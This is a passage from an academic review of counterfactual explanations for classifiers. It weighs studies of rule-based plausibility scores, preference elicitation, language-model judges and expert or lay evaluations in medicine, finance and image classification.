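DANCE had the best plausibility scores overall on 140 public datasets, but these scores provide little evidence about expert knowledge. Bobek and colleagues measured plausibility with the same penalty that DANCE minimises, and a program had learned all the graphs because nobody could collect expert graphs for so many datasets. Only a separate case study in email marketing used expert-validated graphs. DANCE also produced less varied sets of counterfactuals than DiCE and the 2017 method. When features depend strongly on one another,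 counterfactuals can differ in fewer ways, so an expert has less to choose from.

### Why a rule-based score can be perfect

A control experiment by Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, shows this circularity clearly. They wrote their rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user states conditions and a solver lists the combinations that meet them. The classifier predicts income from five features in the census data. The rules keep age and sex fixed, let education move one level at a time and weekly hours change by 5 or 10, and limit occupation to a list of permitted moves. PACE first tries permitted changes to one feature, then combinations if none flips the prediction.

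Plausibility here means the share of counterfactuals that obey the rules.

| Method | Cases | Validity | Plausibility by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, no rules | 1,000 | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Random search, no rules | 1,000 | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| PACE | 1,000 | 24.0% | 100% |
| Random search, rule-breaking proposals discarded | 200 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Random search among permitted changes | 200 | 29.5% | 100% |
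| PACE | 200 | 29.5% | 100% |

The last three rows are the control. When random search had the same permitted changes as PACE, it matched PACE's 100 per cent plausibility and its validity. PACE can't return a counterfactual that breaks the rules, so its plausibility score had to be 100 per cent. It would be 100 per cent even under unreasonable rules, such as ones that permitted only a change of sex.

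Iakovets and colleagues conclude that the gain in plausibility comes mainly from stating the rules, not from the solver. The solver becomes useful when the rules permit many changes, because a random search with a limited number of tries will miss some of them. With about 700 permitted combinations per person, an exhaustive search found a valid counterfactual in 77 per cent of cases, while 80 random tries found one in 67 per cent.

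They also measured plausibility by data density, which does not depend on the rules. The average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training records was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for unconstrained search. This is better evidence, though the rules may have produced part of this difference by keeping the changes small, since a counterfactual near the original is also near a real record.

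The rules are open to dispute. They let a person gain a degree while their age stays fixed, which breaks the rule that all four of Afrabandpey and Spranger's data scientists accepted. They also let education move down a level, so a counterfactual can take away somebody's doctorate and still count as plausible. They allow a clerk to become an executive in one move but don't allow a repair worker to go into sales.

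A fixed list of rules can't make exceptions for individuals, as an expert could for a repair worker who had, say, run a shop for ten years. The strictness of the list also largely determines how many people get an explanation at all. Under the original rules, 76 per cent of the cases had no counterfactual. When Iakovets and colleagues tested larger rule sets, widening the permitted moves to as many as six steps, that share fell to 17 per cent.

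### Learning how hard each change is

A rule permits a change or forbids it, but many preferences are a matter of degree. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, store such preferences as weights in the distance:

weighted distance = Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by raising her income by 5 per cent of the income range or by reducing the amount she asks for by 10 per cent of the loan range. Without weights, the distances are 0.05 and 0.10, so the rise in income looks easier. If she finds income three times as hard to change, its distance becomes 0.15, and the smaller loan comes first.

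Choudhury and colleagues first chose the weights themselves. When they asked 20 crowd workers to choose between two ways of getting a rejected loan approved, the workers picked the option with the lower weighted distance only 36 per cent of the time. The workers disagreed with the researchers and with one another about which changes were hard. When two of them ranked the features, both put the loan amount first, but one put credit score second and the other put it last. Weights that an expert set once for everybody would presumably have the same problem. De Toni and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that learned costs for a whole population from experts' answers.

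The main study therefore learned separate weights for each of 41 participants, over two interviews of about an hour. In the first interview, participants imagined themselves as the rejected applicant in 25 scenarios and chose between two counterfactuals each time. The researchers estimated each person's weights from these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every feature a strength. The larger the gap between two features' strengths, the more likely the person is to prefer changing the stronger one. Features that a person readily changes get low weights.

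In the second interview, the researchers tested the weights on new pairs of options. In each pair, one option was closer to the original by ordinary distance and the other by the participant's own weighted distance. Participants chose the personalised option 80.2 per cent of the time on average.

The interviewer also increased a preferred change step by step until the participant rejected it. One participant would not accept any credit score above 780 because exceeding it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20 per cent because they would require a new job. Participants chose rounded amounts such as "$5,500" about as often as exact ones such as "$5,257.29".

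Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the weights in a model of how people choose. The model discards any counterfactual that exceeds one of the person's limits and predicts that the person will choose the remaining one with the lowest weighted distance. They report that it predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84.37 per cent accuracy.

This figure comes from 27 correct predictions in 32 of the 369 scenarios in that part of the study. With so few scenarios, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 93 per cent. The researchers counted only scenarios in which both options were within the participant's limits, so the figure tests the weights but not the limits. They also designed the model from the same interviews, and acknowledge that it may partly fit quirks of those data.

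The stored numbers also leave out the reasons participants gave. If the person who ruled out a 20 per cent rise changes jobs, the limit no longer makes sense, but a program that stored only the number would still enforce it.

### Updating an estimate after each pick

De Toni and colleagues' system, PEAR (Preference Elicitation for Algorithmic Recourse), revises its estimate each time the user picks a favourite plan, instead of waiting for a full set of choices. It assumes that people tend to pick the plan that costs them least, but sometimes don't:

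P(pick plan I | w) = exp(−λ · C(I | w)) / Σ_J exp(−λ · C(J | w))

C(I | w) is the cost of plan I to a person with weights w, and the sum runs over all the plans on the screen. λ sets how consistently people pick the plan with the lowest cost. If λ is 0, picks are random and the system learns nothing from them. After each pick, the system multiplies its previous probability for each possible w by the probability of that pick under w, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

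Suppose Alice could get her mortgage by taking a course or changing jobs. With λ = 1, the system allows for only two possibilities and assigns them equal probability. Alice picks the course.

| | Course costs her 1, job costs 3 | Course costs her 3, job costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pick | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that she picks the course | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability after the pick | 0.88 | 0.12 |

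The expected cost of the course falls from 2 to 1.24, and that of the new job rises from 2 to 2.76. If Alice picks the course again in a similar comparison, the probability of the first possibility rises to 0.98. If she picks the job instead, both probabilities return to 0.50. One careless answer therefore isn't decisive, but it can cancel a careful one.

The real system's weights vary continuously, so it approximates this calculation by sampling. De Toni and colleagues note that domain experts can supply its starting probabilities. The system would then begin with the experts' general knowledge and correct its estimate using each person's choices.

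They tested PEAR on simulated users and measured how much unnecessary cost remained in its final plan. A score of 0 means the plan costs no more than the user's ideal one, and 1 means it is no better than a plan for the average user. After ten questions with four options each and error-free answers, the scores were about 0.09 and 0.15 on the two datasets. With two options and occasional mistakes, they were about 0.40 and 0.45. The lower scores are probably optimistic, because real people make mistakes and choosing from larger menus takes more effort. The simulated users also made their mistakes according to the formula above, which real people may not follow.

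*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a related method that keeps a set of possible cost functions instead of giving each a probability. Each answer narrows the set, and the method then looks for a valid change that accounts for all the remaining cost functions.

*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* reports a pilot in which twelve students tried to overturn a loan rejection with two interfaces. One learned from their ratings of each plan, while the other let them set constraints on any feature but learned nothing. The students' scores for the two did not differ significantly. Some commented that the learning interface was quicker, while others liked having more plans and more control. The paper also reports correlations with the time spent, but one of them is 2.6, which is impossible,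 and the sample is too small for the rest to mean much. Because the students played invented characters, the pilot couldn't show whether the system had learned anyone's real preferences.

Even a good estimate of how hard each change is for a person leaves out the reasons. PEAR could learn from the choices of the applicant with high medical bills that cutting expenses is hard for this person, but not that the cause is an illness. It therefore couldn't infer when the difficulty had passed or whether it applied to someone else with the same bank profile.

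### Language models that predict people's ratings

Somebody still has to supply rules and weights for each new subject or person. A language model might instead learn from past ratings and judge new counterfactuals without further help. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tests this with human ratings of 30 scenarios. The researchers collected answers from 196 people on eight qualities, including feasibility, completeness and trust, then averaged them and sorted each average into low, medium or high.

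Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4, with no training on the ratings, was right 63 per cent of the time. Llama 3 70B, a smaller open model, reached 85 per cent after training on four-fifths of the ratings. But in that test the model had already seen ratings of the same scenarios for other qualities, and most of the qualities are correlated. When the researchers held back all the ratings for some scenarios from training, accuracy was 81 per cent.

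The model did worse than its average where an expert would be most useful. It judged feasibility correctly 67 per cent of the time on scenarios that were new to it, compared with 96 per cent when it had seen other ratings of the same scenarios. Its accuracy was 50 per cent for trust, which here means the belief that the change would bring about the desired outcome. These scores come from only six scenarios, and both models are well behind current ones, so newer models may do better.

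The researchers also trained the model on the individual ratings of four participants. It matched the ratings of three of them 87 to 90 per cent of the time, and those of the fourth only 66 per cent. They suggest that a model could imitate a particular expert, but all their raters were members of the public. They also warn that methods optimised for such a model's ratings may learn to exploit its preferences without becoming more useful to people. And a feasibility rating of "low" doesn't show whether the rater objects to the new salary, the degree or the combination, which is information the next round of the search would need.

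In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had judge models label rewritten texts. They compared how often the label changed according to the judges with how often it changed according to 90 native English speakers. The comparison concerns whether a reader would agree that the text now deserves a different label, rather than the rewrite's validity.

Even the best of the fifteen judge models gave a share of changed labels that differed from the human figure by 22.78 percentage points on average. On sentence pairs for inference, people thought that every rewrite had changed the label, while the judges' figures were 14 to 62 points lower. On film reviews, the judges usually counted changes that people did not see. (The paper describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but that would put some judges above 100 per cent.) Models trained on the same kind of text classified ordinary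 examples best but were often among the worst judges of rewrites.

Chance explains some of the gap, since each human figure comes from only 45 texts. The comparison may also make the judges look better than they are, because two groups can find the same share of changed labels while disagreeing about which texts changed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic process may be inadequate and that people should stay involved. They are concerned with training data, but the same problem arises for any explanation that depends on readers seeing a change of meaning.

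### Automatic feedback in place of the expert's

iFlip, which sends failed rewrites back to a language model with comments, removes the person from the loop altogether. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, tested it on explanations of a BERT classifier. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrote news articles and received written comments on its failures, 90 per cent of the predictions flipped. Three earlier methods flipped between 42 and 64 per cent with the same model. The comments came from the language model itself, which criticised its own rewrites.

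The content of the feedback seems to matter less than the chance to try again. The researchers compared several kinds of feedback on their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters. In one kind, they picked words at random and told the model these were important.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News | Inference, first sentence edited | Inference, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 74% | 51% | 78% |
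| Random words | 97% | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96% | 78% | 66% | 83% |
| Written comments | 98% | 74% | 64% | 77% |

Random words did about as well as real information in most columns. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further rounds sometimes made a valid counterfactual invalid again. An expert-selection system could use both findings without adding work for the expert, by letting the program retry until it has valid proposals to show.

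Three people also rated rewrites of ten news articles. They gave iFlip an average of 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, against 2.93 and 2.67 for two of the earlier methods. Those methods often left the prediction unchanged, so the raters may have been reacting to failed rewrites as much as to poor wording. Judge models also ranked iFlip first.

None of this feedback replaces a specialist's objection. The classifier's confidence measures how close a rewrite is to flipping the label, but not whether the rewrite contains an invented word such as "arquial". A language model might flag the word if it had been trained on enough Spanish anatomical terms. It could not flag a finding that contradicts last month's scan unless it had been given the scan.

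## Whether expert choice makes counterfactuals more plausible

Storing an expert's choices makes sense only if they improve the explanations. They might do so by making the explanations more plausible, which an experiment could test. Researchers would use one classifier, one set of inputs and one generator, which would propose perhaps ten valid counterfactuals for each input. The program would pick one by its usual formula, and an expert would pick one by judgement. Other experts would then rate the plausibility of both picks without knowing which was which.

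The result would be easier to interpret with two more picks, one made at random and one made by a layperson. The random pick would show how much the formula contributes. The layperson's pick would show whether the task needs an expert, since anyone can reject some implausible changes, such as a negative heart rate.

No study seems to have tested whether counterfactuals become more plausible when an expert chooses among proposed changes. The closest is Afrabandpey and Spranger's blind ranking of DiCE with and without rules, but their data scientists stated the rules in advance and never chose among candidates. Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, also did not tell their judges the source of each counterfactual, but they compared two automatic generators. Most other studies only ask people to rate finished counterfactuals,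 as *iFlip* did with three raters. MiMICRI's two experts likewise commented only on prepared scans, and the tests on radiology reports and Chilean tweets had no human judges. Ratings of finished counterfactuals can show how much they could be improved, but not whether an expert's choice would improve them.

### What people change when they edit images themselves

Editing by hand shows what people would change if no program limited their options. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues collected counterfactuals drawn by people and compared them with the output of four programs.

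In the main study, the researchers used a network that read handwritten digits correctly 98.93 per cent of the time, and took 50 of the 107 test images it got wrong. Each of 42 computer science students saw every image with the network's label and the correct one, and edited it with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest changes they could. In a pilot, five more students did the same with 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. As described, the editing tool did not show whether a change had altered the network's prediction.

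The four programs worked on the same images:

- Min-Edit uses the 2017 formula.
- CEM-PN adds a penalty for images that a network trained on real examples reconstructs badly.
- VLK has a similar penalty and also pulls the image towards a typical member of the target class.
- Revise searches among the images that a generative model can produce, instead of adjusting pixels directly.

The students changed far more of each digit than Min-Edit, CEM-PN or VLK did. Only Revise made changes as large as theirs. The students asked for the smallest possible changes did make smaller ones, but still changed more than the programs that look for minimal edits.

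Delaney and colleagues also measured how well each counterfactual represented the class it was meant to belong to. Four of their measures for the digits were:

- *confidence*, the network's average confidence over repeated runs with random units switched off (higher is better)
- *reconstruction*, the error of a network trained on the target class divided by the error of one trained on the original predicted class (lower is better)
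- *local density*, which compares how crowded the data are around the counterfactual and around its neighbours (higher is better)
- *teaching value*, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained only on the counterfactuals, as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on 50 prototypes (higher is better)

| | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | VLK | Revise | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
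| Reconstruction | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Local density | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Teaching value | 42.7 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 50.1 |

The paper concludes that the students' counterfactuals are much more representative than the programs', but the table supports this less strongly than the wording suggests. The students lead on three of the four measures, but only their lead in confidence is large, and confidence reflects the network's reaction more than the realism of the image. Revise scores far better than all the others on local density. The results for the doodles were similarly mixed, though Revise found no counterfactual for many of them.

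The evidence on prototypes is clearer. A program picked prototypes of each class, and the researchers measured how similarly the network responded to each counterfactual and to the prototypes of the correct class. By this measure, the students' images were closer to the prototypes than any program's, for both digits and doodles. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while three of the programs altered a few scattered pixels and Revise returned nothing. People also completed an unfinished pizza that none of the programs could repair.

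These comparisons used the average of all participants' versions of each image. An average can't be further from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so averaging doesn't undermine the finding that people make large edits. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, so the result may look more like a prototype than any single student's drawing. The study also treats what people drew as the standard of plausibility, and no one rated the drawings against the programs' images.

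### Small edits to central-bank sentences

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, that experts and non-experts both prefer minimal changes. Their classifier labels sentences from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee as hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. They compared three counterfactual generators. Polyjuice rewrites a sentence without using the classifier. PPLM steers a language model towards the target label as it generates text. RELITC hides the words that most affect the classifier's output and fills the gaps one at a time.

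Native English speakers rated the fluency of counterfactuals for 100 sentences, giving 1,500 ratings in total. Central-bank employees, including staff of the Federal Reserve Board, then rated the counterfactuals for five of those sentences for both fluency and plausibility. The instructions defined a plausible counterfactual as one that resembles real texts, carries the target sentiment and uses words that fit the domain. Each counterfactual received five ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for the five sentences that both groups rated and the average edit distance over the whole test set.

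| Generator | Edit distance | Fluency, lay raters | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.69 | 2.48 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 0.14 | 3.96 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

Experts rated smaller edits as more fluent (r = −0.56 between edit distance and fluency), but their plausibility ratings had almost no relation to edit distance (r = −0.12, which could easily be chance). They found Polyjuice's rewrites the most plausible, although Polyjuice changed about twice as much as RELITC. They rated none of the generators as good, since a 3 on this scale means "sufficient".

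Much of the experts' dissatisfaction came from misused specialist vocabulary. RELITC learns the committee's terms but misuses them. In one sentence, it replaced "expansion in economic activity" with "impact of the response", so the sentence read that the impact of the response is still robust. This is grammatical, but the experts couldn't tell what it meant. PPLM also misused technical terms and often broke off mid-sentence. Polyjuice uses such terms less, so it has fewer chances to get them wrong, but the experts complained that its changes were often irrelevant.

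Lay raters could replace experts for judging fluency, since the two groups' average ratings never differed by more than 0.22. Only the experts rated plausibility, so we don't know whether lay raters could replace them there too. A lay reader might well have accepted "the impact of the response".

Polyjuice and PPLM both build on GPT-2, a 2019 model, so newer generators may well make fewer of these mistakes. Dobiczek and colleagues tried GPT-4o on 25 sentences and flipped 88 per cent of the predictions with rewrites that seemed plausible to them, but no central banker rated those rewrites. The study could also have tested expert selection with a small addition. Each generator produced up to five versions of every sentence, and a program kept the one with the highest score for the target label. If one banker had also chosen among the versions and others had rated the result, the study could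 have compared expert selection with automatic selection.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The tasks partly explain the difference. In the digit study, the target was each image's correct label. If the network had read a badly written 5 as a 3, the student only had to draw a better 5, which brought the image closer to a prototype. In the bank study, a program assigned the target label at random, so a good counterfactual had to change what the sentence meant.

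The medium also matters, because a program can change an image's label with edits that nobody sees, whereas readers notice even a one-word change to a text. A rotor blade covers many pixels, but people see it as a single addition. The students' edits were also small when counted in meaningful parts, and Delaney and colleagues describe them as sparse changes to high-level features.

The remaining difference is that the students made their own changes, and could make them well, while the bankers had to judge whatever the generators produced. With a weak generator, each extra edit is another chance for a mistake, so the raters may have marked down large edits for their errors rather than their size. PPLM made the largest edits and left the most sentences unfinished, which raters had to penalise under the definition of fluency. Researchers could separate the effect of the experts' role from that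 of the medium by showing the students' drawings and the programs' images to the same raters.

The medium and the quality of the edits seem enough to explain the results, without any real conflict over how much people want changed. A search over pixels is a poor source of candidates for experts to choose from, because it won't propose changes such as adding rotor blades.

### What clinicians accepted

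Nagesh and colleagues used classifiers that predicted, from 48 hours of intensive-care records, whether a patient would need a ventilator, or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), within the next 24 hours. They compared their generator, CF-VAE, with DiCE. CF-VAE is a neural network trained to turn a patient's record into a similar one with the opposite prediction, while changing few measurements.

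Three physicians each judged 40 counterfactuals, ten from each method for each of the two treatments. They said whether each counterfactual convinced them that the prediction would be reversed if the patient had the values it described. To pass, a counterfactual had to be both plausible and relevant to the treatment.

| | CF-VAE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 73% | 23% |
| Ventilator | 60% | 40% |

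Each percentage comes from 30 judgements. The gap for vasopressors is too wide to be due to chance, but the gap for ventilators (18 acceptances against 12) could be. DiCE was also a weak baseline. For one patient, it lowered oxygen saturation from 98 to −98 and heart rate from 60 to −60. Setting DiCE's lower limits to zero would have prevented both changes.

The physicians still rejected 27 per cent of the better method's counterfactuals for vasopressors and 40 per cent for ventilators. Letting an expert choose among several counterfactuals for each patient might avoid many of these rejections. But Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce less varied counterfactuals, which would leave an expert with little to choose from.

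In *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians about advice for preventing type 2 diabetes. Their classifier draws a boundary around low-risk patients in Canadian primary-care records. For each high-risk patient, the program samples 10,000 points inside that boundary and returns the closest one, with age and sex fixed. Seven clinicians filled in an online survey without knowing how the method worked. Two worked in primary care, and the others in endocrinology, surgery, health informatics, emergency medicine and dermatology. The survey showed them high-risk patients with the proposed target values and asked how much they agreed with them.

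The paper gives the clinicians' answers for two patients. The first was a 63-year-old woman with hypertension. The counterfactual lowered her fasting blood sugar from 6.2 to 4.5 mmol/L, her body-mass index from 28.7 to 25 and her systolic blood pressure from 133 to 114. All seven clinicians agreed with the targets, two strongly. But it also lowered her HDL, the "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8, when the desirable level for women is above 1.3. Clinicians can apparently agree with a set of changes without agreeing with each one.

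The second patient was a man of 55 with hypertension and a body-mass index of 44.1, which the counterfactual lowered to 40. Four clinicians agreed with his targets and three disagreed, mainly because they thought the reduction was too small to lower his risk. Lenatti and colleagues reply that it is a fall of 9 per cent, and that they were looking for the smallest change that would work within a fairly short time. But the survey gave no time frame, and the clinicians were often thinking of larger, slower changes.

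The clinicians objected because they doubted that a man with a body-mass index of 40 would be at low risk. That is a disagreement with the classifier rather than a doubt about plausibility in the usual sense, since such a man could exist. A rating of "agree" or "disagree" can't distinguish the two.

### How far experts agree with one another

A four-to-three split is a problem for expert selection as well as for its evaluation. If one of the three objectors had been choosing, the man would have received a different explanation, or none. The clinicians also disagreed before they saw any counterfactual. When they were shown the record of an 84-year-old woman who went on to develop diabetes within a year, four rated her risk as minor, two as moderate and one as major.

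Nagesh and colleagues don't report how often their three physicians agreed. In the bank study, experts disagreed in their comments on the point they were asked to judge. One of PPLM's rewrites was supposed to make a neutral passage dovish. One expert thought it sounded dovish, while another thought it had lost its link to the state of the economy and so was no more dovish than before.

Figures for how far experts agree are available only from related work. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) studies explanations of automatic control systems, such as those that run greenhouses, rather than counterfactuals for classifiers. Its seven expert raters were four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The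 paper calls the agreement on clarity moderate, which overstates it. It also cites earlier work in which groups of experts evaluating medical AI explanations had values between −0.08 and 0.31.

Liedeker and colleagues collected 2,004 ratings from their lay participants, or about 24 complete sets for each explanation. Individual raters agreed little with one another, but their average ratings were more reliable, though still only modestly so. One of the clinical studies had three judges and the other had seven. A proper test of expert selection would need a larger panel than either. It would also need several people to make the selections, because with only one, the result could depend on that person's taste.

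Raters may also fail to separate plausibility from general approval. In Liedeker and colleagues' data, a single underlying factor accounted for 74 per cent of the variation across five rating scales. The central bankers put RELITC first for fluency but Polyjuice first for plausibility, so they did distinguish between the two. Their instructions defined both terms at length, which may have helped.

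Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, recommend using several domain experts because expert reasoning varies. They propose separate four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability, and advise against adding the three scores together. They also note that counterfactuals are harder to validate than explanations that highlight part of an image. Evaluators can compare a highlighted region with the known site of disease, but a counterfactual describes a hypothetical patient.

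### Scores and judges that can mislead

A density score would be much cheaper than the panel, but the two don't always agree. In the intensive-care study, DiCE's counterfactual was more typical of the training data than CF-VAE's for only 2 per cent of patients, and the physicians also preferred CF-VAE. But CF-VAE's advantage in density was just as large for ventilators as for vasopressors, while the physicians' preference for it was much weaker for ventilators. The physicians were also judging relevance, which a density score does not measure.

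In the bank study, Dobiczek and colleagues scored plausibility by measuring how far each counterfactual lay from real sentences of the target class in the classifier's internal representation. PPLM scored as the most plausible, followed by RELITC and then Polyjuice, but the experts ranked them in the opposite order. The differences in score were small and the experts saw only five sentences, so the reversal may be due to chance. Either way, the result gives no reason to trust the score in place of an expert.

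The expert who chooses the counterfactuals cannot also judge their plausibility, because someone who has just discarded every counterfactual that looked wrong will naturally find the remaining one plausible. The result would be almost as circular as PACE's perfect score for following its own rules. Even with separate judges, it may be hard to hide which counterfactuals an expert chose. Experts may tend to choose ones with more changes, as the physician did in the blood-pressure example, and a judge who notices this pattern can guess which ones were theirs.

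### Comparing proposals with changes that people underwent

Records of the same people at two points in time offer a check that depends on neither the selector nor a panel. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, measure how closely a proposed change resembles changes that have actually happened. Let Dᵢ be the change observed in person i between the two dates. The longitudinal distance of a counterfactual x′ from the original x is

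L(x, x′) = min over sets I of s people: (1/s) Σ_{i∈I} ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖

The program finds the s observed changes most similar to the proposed one and averages their distances from it. Averaging over several people keeps one unusual case from making a proposal look normal.

Suppose the records cover three people. The first gained two years of education and aged two years. The second and third gained no education and aged one year and three years, respectively. If s = 2 and distance is the sum of the absolute differences, two proposals compare as follows.

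| Proposed change | Distance from each observed change | Longitudinal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years of education, same age | 2, 3, 5 | 2.5 |
| Two more years of education, three years older | 1, 4, 2 | 1.5 |

The second proposal scores better even though it changes more, because people in the records also get older as they gain education. No one had to write a rule linking education to age. The real measure also divides each feature by how much it usually changes, so changing a feature that rarely changes worsens the score a lot.

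Asemota and Hooker applied it to DiCE's counterfactuals for a classifier that predicts acute respiratory failure, using hospital records from admission and four hours later. When DiCE could alter any of the 1,350 features, about half the counterfactuals changed something immutable, such as the patient's religion. Fewer than a third of the patients received a counterfactual that met the plausibility threshold, roughly the distance of a change seen in one person. When DiCE could alter only vital signs, all its counterfactuals met the threshold, but it found them for just 120 of the 229 patients.

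Asemota and Hooker also built the distance into a search, and tested it on census data with simulated careers. When the target was an income above $50,000, the share of counterfactuals that changed an immutable feature fell from 84 per cent to zero. This is little evidence of greater plausibility, because the simulation never let such features change. The results on validity are more informative. Average validity fell from 93 to 53 per cent, and 22 per cent of people had no valid counterfactual. With a target of $30,000, which more people in the data reach, validity fell only from 96 to 90 per cent.

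The measure works best as a check on expert selection when it has not been used to generate the candidates. Researchers could then compute it for the expert's pick and the program's pick from the same set. It would also test for oversights or biases in the expert's choices. Asemota and Hooker point out that constraints set by users can carry social bias, and that a user may face too many features to make a principled decision about each.

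The measure is closer to feasibility than to plausibility, since it concerns the route from one state to another. It also needs repeated records of the same people, which exist for patients and borrowers, but film reviews have no equivalent. The records show what happened, but not whether anyone chose it or what else they could have chosen. An expert may know of a route that doesn't yet appear in them, such as a training scheme that opened last year, and a pick based on that knowledge would score worse on the measure.

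## Whether expert choice makes explanations more useful

A plausible counterfactual may not help the person who reads it. Researchers measure several kinds of usefulness separately. After seeing some counterfactuals, a loan officer might predict the classifier's next answer more accurately, or notice a fault, such as a reliance on postcodes. The officer might make better lending decisions, including by overruling the classifier when it is wrong. The officer might also be more satisfied with the explanations, or trust the classifier more, although more trust in a bad classifier does harm. Any gain has to justify the extra effort of choosing changes instead of only reading explanations.

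No experiment seems to have measured how useful explanations are when experts choose among the proposed changes. MiMICRI's two experts discussed how swapping parts of the heart in an image could expose a bad classifier, but only in interviews. The controlled experiments used students and other lay participants, and each tested a related feature, such as control over the search or the number of counterfactuals shown.

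### Control over the search

Interactive explanations usually show people more of a classifier's behaviour than static ones do. If people given interactive explanations understand the classifier better, the extra information may be the reason. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of control from the effect of information in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

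Their 64 participants were students of technical subjects, nearly half of them in computer science, and almost all knew little or nothing about explanation methods. Each spent 30 minutes exploring a classifier that used five numbers, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the prediction. The letters had no meaning, so nobody could work out the answer from general knowledge. Participants picked one of ten cases and pressed a button to get ten counterfactuals from a modified version of DiCE, as often as they liked. Five sliders controlled how readily the search changed each feature, and could exclude a feature altogether. The three groups differed in who set the sliders:

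- In the fixed condition, all sliders stayed at zero.
- In the system-randomised condition, the program set them at random before each search.
- In the user-controlled condition, the participants set them.

Participants then said which features mattered, predicted the class of three new cases and, for two others, chose the change most likely to flip the prediction. The table gives the group averages. F measures the differences between groups relative to the variation within them, and a value above about 3.15 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

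| | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases selected plus sets generated) | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 | 8.15 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 | 8.60 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | 0.23 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | 3.33 |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.40 |
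| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 10.89 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 15.25 |

People with control explored about twice as much as the fixed group but understood the classifier no better. The group people were in accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in frustration and 26 per cent in mental demand, but less than 1 per cent in objective understanding. Some of the mental demand probably came from the variety of the counterfactuals, since it was also higher in the randomised group than in the fixed group. Frustration was high only among those who had to use the sliders.

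Participants with control also excluded features 33 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to make the task manageable. The fixed group felt that they understood the classifier best, although their scores were no better. The researchers suggest this was an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate one's grasp of how a complex system works. If so, a drop in self-reported understanding could mean that the controls made people more aware of what they didn't know.

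The study can't rule out a small benefit. With about 21 people in each group, user control could plausibly have lowered objective understanding by as much as 1.2 points or raised it by as much as 0.6, compared with the fixed condition. The classifier was also simple enough for every group to do fairly well, which left less room for control to help.

The sliders may have caused some of the frustration. The paper states that a higher setting made a feature less likely to change, but the formula it describes implies the opposite. If participants learned one version and the program used the other, moving a slider would have had the opposite effect to the one they intended.

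The two groups didn't receive exactly the same information either. The fixed group could request more counterfactuals, but only under the same settings, and requested about one set per case. This difference should have favoured the group with control, so it can't explain why that group did no better. A stricter design would pair participants and show one of them exactly the counterfactuals that the other's choices produced. Any difference in learning would then come from choosing.

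### Stating limits before the search

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, report a more favourable result. They conclude that explanations based on user feedback improved task performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust. Their method, UFCE, comes from Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, who had tested it only with simulated preferences. It works as follows:

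1. The user lists the features that may change and gives a permitted range for each.
2. The program finds similar training cases that already have the desired outcome, and trims the ranges to values found among them.
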